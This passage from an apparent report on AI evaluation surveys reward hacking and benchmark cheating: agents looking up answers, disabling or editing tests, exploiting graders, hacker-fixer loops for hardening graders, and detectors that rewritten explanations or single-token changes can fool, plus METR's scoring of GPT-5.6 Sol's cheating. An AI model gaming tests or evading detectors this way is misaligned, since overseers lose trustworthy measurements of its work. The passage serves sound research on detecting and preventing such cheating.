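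The rate of attempts is probably a poor guide to how often other agents would tamper. It was one half for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design may have tampered nearly every time and the other hardly ever. A trusted reference also has the same limitations as the metric it repeats. It can confirm that a credit model scored 90% on the test, but not that the test represents the people who will apply for loans.

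### If every check is another proxy

An independent check can be useful even though it is also an imperfect proxy for the goal, provided that it doesn't fail in the same cases as the metric. Even a panel of human reviewers measures only what those reviewers noticed that day.

Suppose a metric and a check each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, only 4% of failures get past both, but if they miss the same failures, 20% do and the check adds nothing. Independence matters more under heavy optimisation, because once a system has learned to satisfy the metric every time, the metric misses all of its failures and only the check can detect them.

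Sahoo and Shenk's Confidence Theater Score failed in this way. It was meant to detect responses that only looked lawyerly, but it used the same three features as the reward. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and by then nearly all responses scored about the same, whether or not they were correct.

Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee independence either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also trained language models on rubric scores. They checked the results with a panel of three advanced models from different companies, which they used only for evaluation. When the weak judge GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint. That share rose from 39% to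 65%, whereas it stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger training judge.

The panel of three models still applied the same rubrics as the training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel use the rubrics to compare the model trained with the stronger judge against the original, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Better judges applying the same rubrics would still give little weight to those faults.

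The judgements without rubrics are not conclusive, since the models may have biases, such as one against long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on individual criteria with those of human experts and found agreement within the range seen between human graders. They still describe the panel as a stronger reference but "not ground truth".

Changing the criteria or cases from time to time (rotation) makes it harder to exploit any one of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, each training step ignores a random part of the rubric, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. This reduced the decline in the stronger judge's score but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak in ordinary training, 18.0 points when about 30% of the criteria were left out, and 16.4 points when about half were.

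Rotation works less well if the criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by leaving out similar criteria together. Leaving out too much was harmful, and at 60% the medical score was slightly worse than without the method. Rotation also can't help with a fault that no criterion covers.

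Using a check sparingly helps keep it reliable. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a program on the same 100 reserved cases, and each version would succeed on 70% of cases in the long run. The best version will score about 78% by luck alone. If the developer keeps that version and revises it based on the cases it failed, the reserved cases have become part of the optimisation.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to keep reserved data valid through many more questions than direct access would allow. Analysts may work freely with the training data but can consult the reserved data only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program confirms that and reveals nothing else, so analysts cannot tailor their work to the details of the reserved data. This method does not correct faults in the data or in the way people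 labelled them.

Checks by people or in the real world remain necessary where the automatic checks share an untested assumption, and where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. They are also the only way to find out whether an automatic judge is trustworthy, and evaluators need to repeat them when the system or its users change. The extra effort is manageable if the automatic metric covers every case and people examine a random sample of those it marks as successes.

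The independent check has to measure the outcome itself rather than another sign of it. People have to look at the edited version of a protected photograph, and someone has to find the case named in a legal citation. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from their trained model's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic format check. Five of them were "Boxx v. Long", and only a search of a case-law database can establish whether such a case exists.

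## Testing graders for loopholes and reviewing runs

Checking an AI agent's work by hand takes time, so evaluators usually use a grader, a program that checks the work and gives it a score. The score is a proxy metric, and an agent can sometimes earn it without doing the task. Besides checking outcomes independently, evaluators can search a grader for loopholes before using its scores, and read the record of a run afterwards to see how the agent earned its score.

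### Cheating in agent evaluations

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described cheating in tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, which makes the measurement invalid. One type is solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer. The other is grader gaming, in which the model produces something that the grader accepts but that does not fulfil the task's purpose.

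CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters to whether a measurement is valid. The definition does not depend on what the model intended or whether it broke a stated rule.

CAISI used a language model to search old transcripts, which record an agent's messages, commands and results. People then confirmed every successful case.

| Benchmark | Task | How agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
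| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Found the answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a particular vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They are also averages across models. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified comes entirely from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, which had five such cases in 498 runs (1%). On CVE-Bench, by contrast, models from two companies found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in the tasks.

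Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and that no guess succeeded. Some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores the original files before marking. Attempts also continued without doing harm in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment with a locked evaluator.

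### CAISI's recommendations

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes, state clear rules and agree on the conditions for each benchmark.

Closing a loophole can also block legitimate work. Without internet access, agents cannot look up the answers, but they also cannot install software or read documentation as a human programmer would. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline, but it lets agents install software and visit approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. It also suggests removing files that reveal the answer and adding tests that the agent cannot see.

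Rules can be too strict or too loose. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, even though it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. It had also not told them that they had to use the specified vulnerability. It now recommends stating every rule evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. The clearer instructions also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed transcripts.

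Evaluators need to agree on test conditions even when nobody cheats. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had published.

### The hacker-fixer loop

CAISI found these loopholes after agents had already used them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published a way to look for them in advance. Their method gives three roles to language models:

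1. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round.
2. The fixer studies a successful attempt and changes the grader to reject it.
3. The solver does the task honestly. If its solution passes, the repair stays. If not, the program undoes the repair and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The rounds continue until all three of the hacker's attempts fail or the loop reaches a fixed limit. The rounds must repeat because a task can have several loopholes. In one task, agents found three unrelated ways to pass, so closing one would have left two open.

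To find out how common loopholes are, Zhong and colleagues first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They told three advanced models to look for shortcuts, without showing them the graders' code. The models passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classified 75% of these passes as cheating. The audit found that 323 tasks, or 16%, were exploitable.

This percentage is the share of tasks that a model can exploit when told to try, whereas CAISI measured how often agents cheated without being told to. A more capable model might also find loopholes in the remaining 84% that these three models missed. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. Finding none in a random sample of 49 would put the false-alarm rate below about 6%, but these tasks were not chosen at random.

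The count also depends on how researchers group the tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, reports that 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, are exploitable. Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, so they probably describe the same attacks. The June paper removed duplicates from overlapping collections, which may explain part of the difference. For the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the June paper reports that 15% of tasks are exploitable, and the October paper reports 53%.

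### Results on KernelBench

In KernelBench tasks, a model writes small, fast programs for graphics chips. All the tasks that Zhong and colleagues used share one grader, which compares a program's output with a reference and measures its speed. The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then told a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out 15 exploits that others had already made public. Before the repairs, 62% of its 133 attempts succeeded, and after the repairs none did.

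The success rate of attacks without such hints also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. So a weaker model can protect a grader against stronger ones, at least on this benchmark. But the 133 attempts were repeated trials of only 15 exploits. If each exploit counts as one case, zero successes rule out only success rates above about 18%. With 133 independent cases, they would rule out rates above about 2%.

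The loop was more effective when the hacker could read the grader's code and when repairs made for one task were shared with the others. With neither addition, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found nothing more, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with known exploits in 52% of attempts. That rate was 6% with only shared repairs and 2% with only access to the code.

The number of exploits found is therefore another lower-is-better metric. It can reach zero because the grader is secure or because the hacker is too weak to find the remaining exploits.

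### Why the loop needs a solver

A grader that rejects everything prevents cheating, but it is useless because it also rejects correct solutions. The KernelBench experiment nearly produced one by accident. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution, so the loop kept any repair that this one solution could pass.

The reference solution did not use the standard method of submitting code for graphics chips, although the task instructions demonstrate that method. Some repairs blocked the method along with the exploits. The reference solution continued to pass, and the loop accepted the repairs. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

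| Grader | Known exploits that pass | Attacks without hints that pass | Honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two repairs | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last two graders are equally good if judged only by attacks. In the 11th round, the fixer happened to test a standard solution, noticed the fault and corrected it, raising the honest pass rate to 94%. Over the next two rounds, it copied the faulty repair back from other tasks, and the rate returned to zero.

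The researchers got the grader to accept honest solutions again by showing the fixer examples that the grader had wrongly rejected. If those examples came from the same set used for scoring, the final 98% is not a fully independent result.

### Results on Terminal Bench

Zhong and colleagues used a language model as the solver for 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents do varied technical work at a command line. The protection was much weaker. Known exploits still succeeded in 39% of attempts, down from 50%, and attacks without hints succeeded in 17%, down from 39%. These rates count every attack attempt that passed the grader, including some honest solutions. An AI judge classified 10% of the passing attempts as legitimate.

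The difference is partly because these tasks are more varied, so a repair for one is less likely to protect the others. The known exploits also came from human researchers, and some required ideas that the hacker did not have. Some tasks cannot be graded securely in their present form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment this looks the same as ordinary deletion.

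The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. The solver makes only one attempt after each repair, so it can confirm that one solution still passes but not that all good solutions do. In a task about fixing a statistical program, a new check compared part of the calculation with a reference. It stopped some cheating but also rejected honest solutions that had legitimately changed the calculation.

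In their follow-up, Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate environment that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce, which prevents the agent from tampering with the grader directly. They also added two conditions for accepting a repair. A reviewing model must agree that the repair doesn't change the task, and both the stored honest solutions and a new one from the solver must pass.

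They tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs, and the attacks below come from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5:

| Grading | Honest solutions | Attacks without hints | Known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate environment and loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

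The separate environment accounts for most of the fall in known exploits, but it barely hinders an attacker who can read the grader's code. The loop helps more against that attacker, but the attacker still succeeds 63% of the time. The results cannot be compared directly with those from June because the tasks and models differ and Zeng and colleagues count only passes that a judge confirmed as cheating.

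They also tested the effect of the acceptance conditions by making a single repair with and without them. With the conditions, 93.8% of honest solutions passed, and 83.3% of attacks by an agent that had the grader's code succeeded. Without them, 83.0% of honest solutions passed and 72.5% of attacks succeeded. The repair made without the conditions therefore looked more secure, but it rejected more honest solutions.

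Terminal Bench's official repository uses an earlier version of the loop to audit its tasks. If an audit tries only a few attacks per task, finding no exploit is limited evidence that the task has none. Across all the benchmarks in the October paper, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three attempts about a third of the time.

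### Reading a run

Since some loopholes will remain, evaluators also need to look at how agents obtained their scores. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading some transcripts by hand before building any automatic search. They suggest including successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Either pattern may mean the agent found a shortcut. Choosing transcripts this way helps find problems, but estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

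Transcripts can also explain a score that is too low. In one example, a model scored unexpectedly low on Cybench. The transcripts showed that it sometimes refused steps as too dangerous, so the score partly reflected refusals rather than ability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only a few of these refusals, because models phrase them in many ways.

Language models can search runs by meaning instead of exact words. CAISI found it useful to start with a reviewer that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and then to narrow the criteria after people had checked the results. It also combined the verdicts of several models and gave them each task's intended solution. Without that solution, the models often flagged unusual but legitimate answers as cheating.

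### Hidden tests, AI judges and file monitoring

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three automatic methods of detecting reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and files containing some of the tests, which let the agents copy the expected answers or alter the tests. The researchers reviewed the suspicious submissions by hand.

The first method used hidden tests. The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. This happened 14 times:

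| What the researchers found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A shortcut that worked only for some inputs | 3 |
| An honest program that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest program that missed an unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 alarms were therefore false. The tests also missed three programs by Claude Code that took shortcuts but passed every test. In a few other cases, Claude Code copied answers so incompletely that its program failed even the visible tests, and the method counted these as ordinary failures.

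AI judges, which read the problem and the finished program, did better. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to what the judges found. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and shared many of its gaps, so they were not a fully independent check. They still take few resources to run and could serve as a first filter for obvious copying.

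Monitoring the test files was the least informative method. It flagged one edit and five deletions, all by Gemini CLI. The agent deleted files only after its program had passed, and when it edited one, its program was correct anyway. This method also cannot detect an agent that copies answers without changing the files.

The sample contained only about a dozen cases of reward hacking, too few to rank the best judges. The researchers did not read every submission that all the methods had cleared, so the judges may have missed more cases than the researchers counted. Short contest programs are probably also easier to judge than changes to a large software project.

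The other nine problems had faulty or ambiguous tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex wrote expected answers directly into its program on four of them, but on only one of the 145 clear problems. GPT-5 also made more errors as a judge on the nine problems, with two false alarms and two misses. An unfair grader may encourage cheating, which is another reason to avoid repairs that reject honest work.

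### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Results on one collection of examples may not apply to another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined material from 11 public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Four of the five best models had results on all six datasets. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs of agents using tools, than on the other four datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy, for instance, fell from 95.9% to 82.5%. The share of cheating that the four models caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. The length of the runs may explain these drops, but the datasets also differ in their tasks and in how people labelled them.

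Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2.2% of the honest runs, which was Gemini's false-positive rate across all the datasets, would flag 90 cheating runs and about 218 honest ones. Fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct, so people would still need to review them before anyone changed a score.

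Training a detector on examples helps in some cases but not others. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The area under the curve rose on five of the six datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. A detector trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on similar material but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing.

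### A small detector

Running a large model on every transcript can be expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector with about 14 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They used honest runs and the exploits that Zhong and colleagues had released, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets.

The small detector had an area under the curve of 0.947, close to the 0.951 of GPT-5.4 as a judge. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest runs, the detector caught 83% of the cheating and GPT-5.4 caught 71%, but those figures come from slightly different test sets. On the same 442 runs, the detector caught 91%.

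Belenky and colleagues estimate that the small detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run. They did not measure the ratio, and say it could be anywhere between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth. They compare the electricity a laptop uses with the price a company charges for its model, so the estimate leaves out the cost of the laptop and of training.

Detection generally works less well without the agent's written reasoning. The small detector's area under the curve fell to 0.621 when the reasoning was unavailable, although one model in *RH-Detect* improved.

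The small detector is also easy to fool. When another model rewrote the agents' explanations in neutral language, 7 of 30 cheating runs escaped detection. In a separate test on an artificial text sequence, changing a single token (a word or part of a word) raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 87.7%. The detector might work as a first filter for runs that nobody has optimised against it, but it would be a poor training reward. All its examples came from three agent models, so its accuracy on other models is unknown.

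### Counting detected cases

After detecting cheating, evaluators still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if evaluators discard the five tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026).

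| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three ways of scoring cheating a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cases left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more.

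METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the number of detected cases depends partly on the test's design.

If METR had published only one of the three figures, readers could not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule. Different evaluators may also choose different rules. CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard affected runs when cheating is rare, but should consider automatically marking them as failures when it is common. The choice would hardly matter at the 0.3% cheating rate CAISI found on Cybench, but it changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20.

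Evaluators should publish the scoring rule, the number of detected cases and the result under each reasonable alternative rule. CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, or at least the method of reviewing them. After SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, other people could check the published runs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

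Confidentiality can limit what evaluators release. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post because the post drew on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
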